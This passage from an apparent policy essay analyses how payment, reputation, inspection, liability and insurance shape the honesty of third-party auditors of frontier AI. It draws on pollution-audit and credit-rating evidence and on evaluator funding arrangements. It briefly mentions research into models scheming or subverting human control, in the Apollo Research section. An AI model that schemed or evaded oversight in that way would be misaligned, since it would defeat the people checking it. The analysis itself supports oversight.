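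A flat fee also gives the auditor a reason to test less, because the auditor keeps whatever it doesn't spend on testing. An auditor that tests less will miss more faults and pass more dangerous systems, even if it has no preference for either verdict.

### Pay can bias an auditor who means to be honest

The formula suggests that bias is calculated, but auditors can also favour a client without noticing. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2010) tested this in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*. Their participants read the same information about a company for sale. Some acted for the seller, who wanted a high valuation, and others for the buyer, who wanted a low one. The participants then privately estimated the company's value, and earned more if their estimates were close to the judgement of impartial experts.

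Those private estimates still favoured the side each participant had worked for and were consistent with the participants' public statements. If the participants had merely been lying for their clients, they would have stopped exaggerating once accuracy paid better. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

Professional accountants may be just as prone to favour whoever hires them. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore reported giving practising auditors a set of accounting cases. The auditors were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts if they imagined that the company had hired them than if they imagined working for an outside investor, even though no real fee was at stake.

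If bias is often sincere, an auditor's evident honesty is weak evidence that its verdict is unbiased. Telling auditors to be objective will also achieve little, because they think they already are. Sincere bias should be strongest where the evidence is ambiguous. METR described much of its evidence from inside Anthropic as ambiguous, so even a scrupulous evaluator could read it in the way that suited its funders or hosts.

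These experiments don't isolate the effect of money, because participants took a side as well as receiving an incentive. Taking a side may be enough to bias someone's judgment. An unpaid evaluator could come to share the outlook of a developer's staff after months in its offices, or that of a campaigning charity they work for.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this bias comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to submit yearly pollution audits to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe a two-year trial of a different system. Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

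The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer choose.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
3. An independent team repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen, but not where.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

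Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit, a pattern that careless measurement would not produce.

Out of every 100 plants, 59 were over the limit, but the auditors failed only 7. Even if all 7 were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed. A plant with a pass therefore had at least a 56% chance of breaking the limit, compared with 59% for a plant picked at random. Even a regulator that knew exactly how biased the auditors were could have learned almost nothing from their passes.

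Across all the pollutants studied, auditors under the old system falsely reported that a plant complied in 29% of cases. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to do so, which lowers the rate to roughly 6%. Many of the audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully about the plants assigned to them than about the plants that had hired them. Their false reports were therefore not a sign that they didn't know how to measure pollution.

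Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure. An honest AI audit may not have the same effect if nobody can act on a bad result.

#### What the experiment can't separate

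Every plant in the new system received all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the results. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditor's reason to please the plant, while back-checks made false readings more likely to be caught. The fixed fee was also meant to cover the cost of proper measurements, which the old market price often did not, so some auditors may have improved simply because they could now afford to do the work. Comparing the two years doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy pay either, because by the second year auditors had also learned that the back-checks were real.

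This matters for AI because central payment is much easier to copy than back-checks. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against the same legal limit. An AI evaluator can likewise repeat a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but nobody can remeasure the probability of a catastrophe. If back-checks caused most of the improvement in Gujarat, a central fund for AI audits would improve a report's test results much more than its overall opinion.

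### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched, which gives some evidence about the effect of payment alone.

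Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid for them, but rose to match Moody's once issuers paid. Jiang and colleagues found the increase only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, namely those expected to bring higher fees or those of lower credit quality. A general change in the agency's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. Jiang and colleagues used Moody's, which issuers were already paying, as their benchmark, so the study shows that the two agencies' ratings converged but not which agency had been right. Investors who want a high return from a bond might even prefer an agency that is too strict. The results are good evidence that ratings move towards the interests of whoever pays, but weaker evidence that they become less accurate.

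It would be hard to get the users of AI audits to pay for them. Once an auditor publishes a verdict, anyone can read it for free, so each insurer or customer would rather let another pay. Economists often say that credit rating agencies began charging issuers instead of investors partly because cheap photocopying let investors share ratings they hadn't bought. An insurer could still commission a private audit of a system it was about to cover, but the public would learn the result only indirectly, from the premium.

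### An evaluator with no client to please can still mislead

Changing who pays the evaluator doesn't help if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 rounds of interaction among six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers, with language models playing some of the organizations. They acknowledge that real evaluators face conflicts of interest when they take money from developers or sell them services, but in their simulation, test scores can mislead customers without any such conflict.

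This happens only when the tests reward different abilities from those customers need and developers discover that training for the tests raises their scores faster than serving customers does. Keeping the test questions private, a common remedy, narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most of the tests but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private questions rewarded.

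Dave and colleagues present these results as hypotheses for others to test. They set the customers' needs by hand and chose tests that didn't match those needs, so their setup produced part of the gap. Their argument still applies to any plan to reform pay. A fund that hires a perfectly neutral evaluator to run a standard test may get an honest score but learn little about safety from it, especially after developers have had a year to train for the test.

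### Who pays for AI audits in 2026

#### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic is directly paying Accenture, its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. According to The Straits Times, the company justified direct payment by citing the "importance and urgency" of the work and said that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that Anthropic had already proposed this in a June policy framework.

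Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. This money is an investment by both companies, not a fee paid to Accenture. Accenture's share could make it less dependent on Anthropic if it goes on to evaluate other developers, as the agreement allows, but could also make it more eager to keep Anthropic, its first and best-known client.

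Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a larger source of bias than the fee. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, built around its Claude models, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture would therefore have a reason to be lenient even if Anthropic promised never to retaliate. A finding that Claude was dangerous would make it harder for Accenture's consultants to sell projects that use Claude, and might raise doubts about Accenture's own systems.

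Anthropic deserves some credit for saying publicly that evaluation shouldn't be funded this way, since the admission weakens its own announcement. But the admission doesn't change Accenture's incentives. Anthropic also hasn't set a date for switching to pooled or government money, so "in the long term" could mean two years or ten.

#### METR

Donations fund METR. In August 2026, it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. In 2024, the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders housed at TED, committed about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research organization RAND, according to RAND (2024).

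If a thorough audit of one company costs about $5 million a year, in line with Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates, $71 million would pay for 14. METR therefore doesn't need any developer's fee to survive. But it still needs developers' models and free computing, so V in the formula above would be the value of future access instead of future profit.

A developer can have some influence over an evaluation even when it doesn't pay the evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that METR was not paid for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

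#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Its protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI has given the assessors very different amounts of time and access. By varying access in this way, a developer could reward a lenient assessor without paying it more.

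Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the clearest terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment for the six-week pilot. OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

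The two organizations also intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't settled the details. During the pilot, Transluce will know that OpenAI is still deciding how much to show it next time. That gives Transluce a reason to please OpenAI, as the hope of repeat business would, even though no money is involved. Transluce's promise to report refusals reduces this problem, because OpenAI can't cut Transluce's access during the pilot without the public finding out. The promise helps less with the follow-up, which could fail to take place for many innocent reasons.

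Apollo Research has competing interests. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, partly to examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, so a bad result could reflect on work it took part in. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, Watcher, and alarming findings could increase demand for it.

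Goodfire's role looks least like an audit. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work, though he welcomes the help. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire had turned it down. If the report is right, even a small chance of a renewed offer could matter more than any fee, since a 1% chance of a $5 billion sale has an expected value of $50 million to Goodfire's owners. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders cared about something besides the price, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a later offer.

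#### The evaluators' open letter

Evaluators published their open letter on independence the same day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. The letter's minimum conditions rule out ownership or control by frontier developers, "other significant commercial business with them", and rewards that depend on the findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition, because its business group dedicated to Claude seems significant, although the letter doesn't define that term. Transluce's unpaid pilot and METR's work for both companies seem to meet all three conditions. Goodfire is harder to classify, because it's unclear from the letter whether a developer's partial stake, like the one Anthropic got by investing in Goodfire, counts as ownership.

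These conditions cover only the most obvious forms of biased pay. They would permit a flat fee from the developer, even if the evaluator hoped for a new contract every year. They also don't address free computing, the fear of losing access, or donors with strong views. These omissions may be deliberate, since the letter calls the conditions a minimum, and a stricter list might have left almost no evaluators to choose from. The evaluators behind the letter also have an interest in the rules, because a ban on other business excludes large consultancies that might compete with them but does little harm to nonprofits. The ban is still sound, because Accenture's other business gives it a reason to be lenient.

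### Pooled funds

Pooling developers' payments makes an auditor's income depend less on its verdict about any one developer. Suppose six developers each pay $5 million a year into a voluntary fund that supports a single auditor. If the auditor fails one developer's system and that developer leaves the fund, the auditor loses a sixth of its income instead of a whole contract. If one developer instead provides half the money, the auditor risks half its income by failing that developer. A compulsory levy removes this risk because no developer can leave.

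Pooling protects the auditor less when its findings affect the whole industry. If the auditor concludes that a practice common to all six developers is unsafe, all six may press the government to cut the levy, which would put the full $30 million at risk. An auditor with pooled money may therefore be impartial between developers but lenient about practices they share.

#### Who collects and who allocates

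Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund. They argue that AI developers should pay into it because developers profit from the risks and know the most about them. One body would decide which auditors qualify, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign the auditors and pay them. Neither developers nor auditors would help govern the fund. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and developers would pay on a sliding scale.

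Auditors would bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan. A committee of fixed-term members would reject technically inadequate bids before comparing costs. A developer couldn't choose its auditor, but could object to one that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills. The fund would pay the auditor as agreed stages were completed, provided the auditor had followed its plan or justified any changes.

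When an auditor is paid for following its plan, its fee doesn't depend on its verdict. It also has less incentive to save money on tests, because it has to run the ones it promised. But the committee that judges the bids gains a great deal of influence. An auditor that wants another assignment has a reason to propose methods the committee favours and to avoid embarrassing it, so the committee's bias could spread to every auditor that depends on the fund.

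#### What other industries' funds show

The closest American precedent for pooled auditor pay is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies and collects compulsory fees from those companies. Kalkar and colleagues use it as a model for an AI fund. But the fees pay for the supervision of auditors, and each company still pays its own auditor for the audit. The board is therefore evidence that a government can collect such a levy, but not that pooled pay makes auditors more accurate.

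Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm at the firm's expense. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, so a firm can pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. Going by the experience of rating agencies, the regulator should be much more wary of a reviewer the firm appointed than of one it appointed itself.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, is funded through an irrevocable trust. Meta first provided $130 million to cover six years and has since added more. It can't take the money back after a decision it dislikes, so each decision is fairly well protected. But the board depends on Meta for the next payment, and that dependence grows as the trust runs down. An AI company could protect an evaluator better by replenishing such a trust every year, so that the evaluator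 always has several years of income in reserve.

Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. The agency decides whether a drug is safe, and companies cannot choose another regulator. But the fees came with review deadlines, and *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The agency disputed the analysis. If the finding is correct, an industry can influence its reviewers through the conditions attached to the money, without favouring any one company. AI developers that paid into a fund for audits would have a similar interest in a rule that every audit finish within two weeks.

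#### What bias donors and governments bring

Donors who fear a catastrophe can make an evaluator strict, as in the example of the $10 million grant. They also rarely learn whether a verdict was accurate, so they may judge an evaluator by how much attention its reports get, and warnings get more attention than reassurances. A large group of funders with varied interests weakens this pressure, as a pool of developers does. The Audacious Project's funders, for example, also support work on health, education and the environment.

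Government funding makes evaluators independent of companies and donors but exposes them to political pressure. A legislature that sets the budget every year can cut an evaluator's funding over a verdict it dislikes. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that licenses auditors may need protection from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. Salary caps make it easier for AI companies to hire away the experts a public body needs.

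Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of the permanent inspectors regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors work for a public agency with a legal right to be there, while METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. Even if the government funded METR, Anthropic could still end the invitation unless the law also gave METR a right of access.

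A fund could also pay for checks on the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident responses, and neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto its use. This reserve is the part of their plan most like Gujarat's back-checks. A company or donor that wanted more reliable audits could start back-checks now, without waiting for a law, by paying a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of the first one's tests.

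## What an auditor loses by a false verdict

A repeat test can keep an auditor honest only if the auditor loses something when its report turns out to be false. The loss needed depends on how much the auditor gains by misreporting, how likely someone is to find out, and how soon.

### The condition for honesty

Suppose an auditor knows that a system is dangerous. Let G be what it gains by passing the system anyway, L what it loses if someone exposes the false pass, p the chance of exposure, T the number of years until exposure, and r the yearly rate at which the auditor discounts later losses. An auditor that cares only about its own interests will report truthfully if:

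G < p × L / (1 + r)^T

If a false pass brings an auditor future business worth $20 million and the chance of exposure is 5%, the loss from exposure, L, has to exceed $400 million to make the false pass unprofitable on average. If exposure comes ten years later and the auditor discounts at 10% a year, each dollar of loss counts for 39 cents today, so L has to exceed about $1 billion.

Few AI auditors have that much to lose. METR is unusually well funded, with about $71 million in recent commitments. An auditor that could lose at most $71 million would turn down $20 million for a false verdict only if the chance of being exposed immediately was above 28%, or the chance of being exposed ten years later was above 73%.

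A false verdict about a rare harm is unlikely to be exposed. A 5% chance of exposure, for example, might combine a 10% chance that the danger ever causes visible harm with a 50% chance that investigators then trace the harm to a bad audit. By then the people who signed the report may have left. The auditor can also reply that "low risk" never meant no risk, and that the public was unlucky. After the worst catastrophes, there might be no court or customer left to punish anyone. A falsified test score is easier to expose. If another evaluator has a 50% chance of exposing it after one year, any loss above $44 million is enough to deter the falsification.

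The condition also assumes that the auditor is sure the system is dangerous. An auditor that sees only a 10% chance of danger expects a tenth of the loss, so L has to be ten times as large before it will fail the system. In the example without delay, a loss of $400 million deters the auditor only from passing a system it is sure is dangerous. Making it fail every system with more than a 1% chance of danger would take a loss of $40 billion. An even larger loss would make the auditor too strict, because people rarely find out that a system was wrongly failed.

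### When reputation is enough

An auditor's reputation is often the most valuable thing it can lose. Credit rating agencies cited this risk in their defence after the subprime mortgage crisis, when critics accused them of being deliberately lax. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) examined this defence with a formal model in *Rating the raters* and found that reputation disciplines an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough.

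The first result fits the honesty condition, because an agency that is exposed also loses income from its other work. The second makes sense because an agency's ratings are worth the most when investors trust it completely. Mathis and colleagues also found that the three main agencies gave their top rating to a growing share of subprime mortgage securities over the eight years before the study. That fits the model, though it doesn't prove that the agencies reasoned this way.

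Frontier audits resemble complex securities, and specialist auditors do little else, so the model suggests that reputation alone won't keep specialists honest when their income comes from developers' fees. A large firm with other customers has more to lose, but this encourages honesty only if those customers want accurate verdicts. Accenture's projects built on Claude don't meet that condition, because an honest failing verdict could damage them as much as an exposed lie. A laboratory that also certified electrical goods would be a better example.

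#### Fear of looking biased

Fear for its reputation can also lead an unbiased auditor to misreport. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) models a decision-maker who doesn't know whether his adviser shares his aims or always pushes in the same direction. The adviser reports imperfect information about which of two states is true. The true state then becomes public, the decision-maker revises his opinion of the adviser, and the adviser reports to him again on a new question.

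Suppose readers think an auditor is equally likely to be unbiased or to call every system safe. Half of all systems are safe, and an unbiased auditor's tests are right 80% of the time. If unbiased auditors report what they find, Bayes' rule gives readers' new confidence that the auditor is unbiased:

| What the auditor says | What readers later learn | Confidence that it is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
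| Dangerous | Anything | 100% |
| Safe | The system was safe | 44% |
| Safe | The system was dangerous | 17% |
| Safe | Nothing | 33% |

Even a correct verdict of "safe" lowers readers' confidence in the auditor from 50% to 44%. An unbiased auditor that wants readers to believe its later reports therefore has a reason to call a safe system dangerous. Morris shows that this can happen even if the adviser cares only about good decisions now and in the future.

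In the same model, reputation also makes biased advisers less biased and helps the decision-maker learn whom to trust. Either benefit may or may not outweigh the harm to honest advice. The balance is probably worse for frontier AI than in the model, where the truth always comes out. Readers who never learn whether a system was dangerous will judge the auditor by its verdict alone, so being right does nothing for its reputation. They could reduce this problem by judging auditors on how well their results hold up when others repeat the tests, instead of on how often they pass systems.

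### Paying auditors unless they miss something

A government that doesn't want to rely on reputation could tie auditors' pay to their performance. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) propose "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every auditor and takes the money back if it finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. They argue that paying auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they find would fail.

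In the model, AI companies gain speed by neglecting safety. Auditors decide whether to invest in good tools, which catch 60% of unsafe companies. Without them, auditors catch none. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave, but the government can't. Good tools leave an auditor 1 unit worse off than poor ones, and the government's reward is 1.2 units per company.

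Under the bounty, companies behave safely whenever they face a good auditor. The good auditor then has nobody to catch and loses 1, while a poor auditor breaks even. Auditors therefore learn to stop investing, and companies go back to taking risks. Under vigilant incentives, auditors do better by investing. A good auditor keeps its reward and ends up with 0.2, while a poor one loses the reward because its companies are unsafe, and ends up with 0.

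Bova and colleagues simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies learning from more successful peers. In cases where society wants more safety than companies would choose by themselves, vigilant incentives led many auditors to invest, though some still became complacent. Adding bounties weakened the scheme. Very large rewards also did harm, because auditors then slowed companies down even where the risks were small.

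The case against bounties carries over well to frontier AI, since developers work closely with their auditors and can see what those auditors can detect. It also applies to prestige, because if an auditor gets its next assignment by making dramatic discoveries, it gets little credit for deterring the danger.

The case for vigilant incentives carries over less well. It requires a government that monitors AI companies itself and discovers what auditors missed. If the government discovers only 5% of misses, a poor auditor keeps its reward 95% of the time, so the reward has to be more than 20 times the extra cost of good tools for them to be worth buying. This is the honesty condition again, with the cost of good tools in place of the gain from a false pass. The scheme also worked less well in simulations with only about ten AI companies, and the frontier has few developers. Auditors may refuse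 to take part if one miss could ruin them. Auditors in the model also always act on the unsafe behaviour they find, so the model covers carelessness but not bias.

### Whether auditors expect a check

Penalties for false passes work only if someone discovers the false passes. But the harder auditors work, the less reason anyone has to check them, and auditors who expect no checks have less reason to work hard. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares two ways to solve this problem.

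In the model, a project is equally likely to be good or bad. An auditor always passes a good project and catches a bad one with a probability equal to the auditor's effort. An investor can then pay to verify a clean report, and the auditor suffers a penalty if the investor proves that the project was bad. In one arrangement, which represents accountants reviewing one another's work, the investor has private information about the project and decides after the audit how thoroughly to check. In the other, which represents government inspection, the investor has no private information but commits to a level of checking before the auditor starts.

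The table shows the results of their formulas for an example in which the auditor's penalty is 0.8 times the parameter that sets the cost of its effort, and the investor's stake is 0.8 times the parameter that sets the cost of checking.

| What the investor has | Bad projects the auditor catches | Chance that a check exposes a false pass | Bad projects that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither information nor commitment | 15% | 37% | 54% |
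| Commitment only | 19% | 48% | 42% |
| Perfect private information only | 32% | 80% | 14% |

The auditor makes more effort when the investor has better private information, because the investor will concentrate checks where a pass is likely to be false. Gao and colleagues show that private information is better than commitment if it is accurate enough. As checking gets more expensive, commitment becomes more attractive relative to private information.

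Readers of AI audits have some private information. A customer sees a system make mistakes, and an insurer sees claims. This information is useful for judging common failures but is of little use for judging the risk of a rare catastrophe, and checking a frontier audit is expensive. For catastrophic risks, a public inspector should therefore fix the number of inspections in advance. This result is limited because the model assumes that the auditor truthfully reports whatever it finds and varies only its effort, whereas a lenient auditor could work hard and still hide what it found.

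#### Inspectors who don't turn up

An inspector must also be able to keep its commitment to inspect. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) studies a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has the capacity to do the job. A constrained inspector carries out few inspections however hard it tries, while a capable one can inspect more often by trying harder, although some of its planned inspections still don't happen. The same reasoning applies to an audit organization and the public body that oversees it.

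In Lukyanov's numerical example, a constrained inspector inspects 2% of the time, and a capable inspector trying its hardest inspects 80% of the time. If both kinds are equally likely, the auditor expects a 41% chance of inspection. After one period without an inspection, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the inspector is constrained from 50% to 83%, and the expected inspection rate falls to 15%. An auditor that gains 1 from an undetected violation, loses 4 from a detected one, and considers only the current period will break the rules if the rate is below 22%. A single period without an inspection can therefore remove the deterrent even when the inspector is doing all it can.

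It takes longer to persuade an auditor to break the rules if it cares about its future. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed inspections leads every auditor to break the rules unless it is committed to obeying them. In the example, a run of 61 periods guarantees this for an impatient auditor and 9,892 for a very patient one, but these lengths are sufficient for the proof and don't forecast when an auditor will break the rules. A single completed inspection can also restore the belief that the inspector is capable.

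Lukyanov's main assumptions fit a new AI oversight body fairly well, because nobody knows how much capacity it will have, experts are scarce, and auditors will notice whether inspectors come. Lukyanov finds that a higher minimum rate keeps the expected inspection rate higher after a run of missed inspections, even if the maximum rate must fall to keep the starting average the same. A new body might therefore do better to guarantee a few inspections than to announce many that it may have to cancel.

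However, the example assumes that an inspection detects 90% of violations. If it detected only 10%, an auditor that thinks only of the present wouldn't be deterred even if inspection were certain, because it would gain 1 nine times for every time it lost 4. For biased opinions about catastrophic risk, the detection rate may be closer to 10% than to 90%.

### Institutions that could impose the loss

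#### Repeat tests by a public body

Repeat tests make exposure more likely and make it happen sooner. Suppose a public body repeats half of an auditor's tests, chosen at random, and recognizes a falsified result 90% of the time. The chance of exposure is then 45%, and a loss of $45 million outweighs a $20 million gain. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers start funding checks on the quality of audits and publish the results.

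The main objection is that back-checks like those in Gujarat work for test results but not for an overall judgement. A public body could give the same evidence to a second team, but two honest teams may disagree when the evidence is ambiguous. Punishing every disagreement would teach auditors to give the expected answer.

#### Inspection of auditors

American accountants largely regulated themselves through peer review until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit whose standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. An auditor that lost accreditation would lose all its future audits, perhaps years before any disaster exposed its mistakes.

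Inspectors can check working papers for signs of bias without having to know whether the system is dangerous. They might find a test dropped after a bad result, or a conclusion softened after the client called. But an auditor can follow every procedure and still resolve each doubtful point in the client's favour. Research on the accounting board reflects this limit. According to the studies that Gao and colleagues review, both peer review and public inspection can improve audits, but the evidence is mixed on which works better. One study found that inspections mainly improved audits by the four largest firms, and others found that the burden of inspection pushed small firms out of the market.

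Losing small firms would do more harm in AI, which already has few qualified auditors. Losing them would also weaken the threat of revocation. If only three organizations can audit a frontier developer, a regulator will hesitate to ban one of them, and all three will know that. Fines, or a ban on the individuals responsible, would be easier to carry out. Peer review would need fewer new staff, but AI evaluators mostly know one another, and a reviewer may be lenient with a colleague who could review them the next year.

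#### Legal liability

Courts could make an auditor compensate people harmed by a system it wrongly passed. The Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on proposed state policy, argues that liability scales automatically with risk. Greater harm leads to a larger claim, so regulators don't have to set a penalty for each danger in advance. Developers, users and intermediaries could limit litigation by agreeing in contracts to divide or waive liability among themselves. Those contracts wouldn't limit claims by outsiders, who aren't party to them.

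The argument concerns AI companies and is weaker for auditors. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that current law generally makes developers liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. Someone suing an auditor might also have to prove that an honest report would have stopped the release. Trout (2024) would make developers strictly liable, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. It would also make them exclusively liable, because they can reduce the risk most cheaply, so the auditor would pay nothing.

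The most serious objection is that auditors can't pay for a catastrophe. An organization with $71 million loses the same amount whether the harm is $100 million or $100 billion. The threat of bankruptcy could also drive careful auditors out of the field or make them fail every doubtful system. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow established best practice. This would keep honest auditors in business, but it might also protect lenient ones who followed the procedures. Excluding deliberate misreporting from this protection would help if victims could prove it.

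#### Insurers' own capital

AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers, under which insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments of risk. An insurer that underestimates the danger charges too little and loses money on claims, while one that overestimates it charges too much and loses customers to a competitor. Insurance therefore penalizes errors in both directions, whereas most penalties for auditors apply only to false passes.

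Insurers may also have reasons to improve safety that individual companies lack. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for that, while an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. An insurer of several AI developers could likewise gain from research that makes all their systems safer. Under Trout's proposal, insurance would be compulsory for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, with a risk-based fee for each training run. He recommends basing the fee on computing power. A fee based only on computing power would be easy to calculate, but it would give a developer no discount for better safeguards and an insurer no reason to commission an audit.

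The main objection is that insurers know too little to price the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards they claim are real. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no reliable way to verify customers' security, so they priced the risk without doing much to reduce it. Some insurers would rather avoid AI altogether. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked the American authorities to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle such requests quickly, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover for AI risks.

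Insurers would need auditors to tell them what safeguards a developer has. But it is better for an insurer to hire the auditor than for the developer to do so, because the insurer has to pay the claims and loses money if the auditor passes a developer it should have failed. The insurer could also compare the auditor's verdicts with later claims, at least for common losses such as those from faulty software or leaked data.

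For catastrophes, an insurer has the same problem as an auditor. If a policy covers at most $1 billion, a disaster that does $100 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $1 billion. The insurer may also collect premiums for decades before a rare disaster happens, and competitors that ignore the risk can undercut it in the meantime. Higher policy limits and rules requiring insurers to hold enough capital would give insurers more to lose, but would also make cover more expensive and give more insurers a reason to leave the market.

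## Several auditors with different leanings

Where no court, insurer or inspector can penalize false verdicts enough to deter them, the public could consult two auditors with opposite biases and hope that each makes up for the other. In the earlier example, the lenient and the strict auditor could both examine all 1,000 systems. The table gives the average number of systems with each pair of verdicts, assuming for now that the auditors' errors are independent. This means the second auditor is no more likely to pass a dangerous system that the first passed than one that the first failed.

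| Verdicts | Safe systems (of 900) | Dangerous systems (of 100) | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 534.6 | 1.2 | 0.2% |
| Lenient passes, strict fails | 356.4 | 58.8 | 14% |
| Lenient fails, strict passes | 5.4 | 0.8 | 13% |
| Both fail | 3.6 | 39.2 | 92% |

The lenient auditor's pass adds little to a strict pass, which already lowers the chance of danger to 0.4%. The lenient auditor is more useful after a strict fail, because it splits the 458 systems that the strict auditor fails into 43 that are almost certainly dangerous and 415 that are probably safe. But those 415 systems still have a 14% chance of danger, close to the public's initial estimate of 10%. So in about four cases out of ten, the strict auditor fails a system and the lenient one passes it, as everyone expected, and the public learns very little.

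The pair beats one neutral auditor only if the highest risk the public accepts is below about 5.5% or above about 50%. At 1%, a pass from the neutral auditor doesn't change the public's decision, so the public refuses every system and loses 900. It loses 558 with the strict auditor alone and 484 with the pair. At 8%, the pair's loss is 379, barely better than the strict auditor's 383 and much worse than the neutral auditor's 275. Two neutral auditors would match the biased pair at 1%, and at 8% they would reduce the loss to 134. Opposite biases are therefore no advantage in themselves, and the reason to use a biased pair is that the public may not be able to find two neutral auditors.

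### Two opinions about one quantity

Opposite biases can be more useful when auditors give opinions that nobody can check. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied two experts who both know the truth and report in turn, the second after hearing the first. If both lean the same way, the decision-maker never gains by consulting both rather than just the less biased one. When a slightly lenient auditor exaggerates a system's safety, a very lenient one has no reason to correct the exaggeration. Consulting both experts always helps if they lean in opposite directions.

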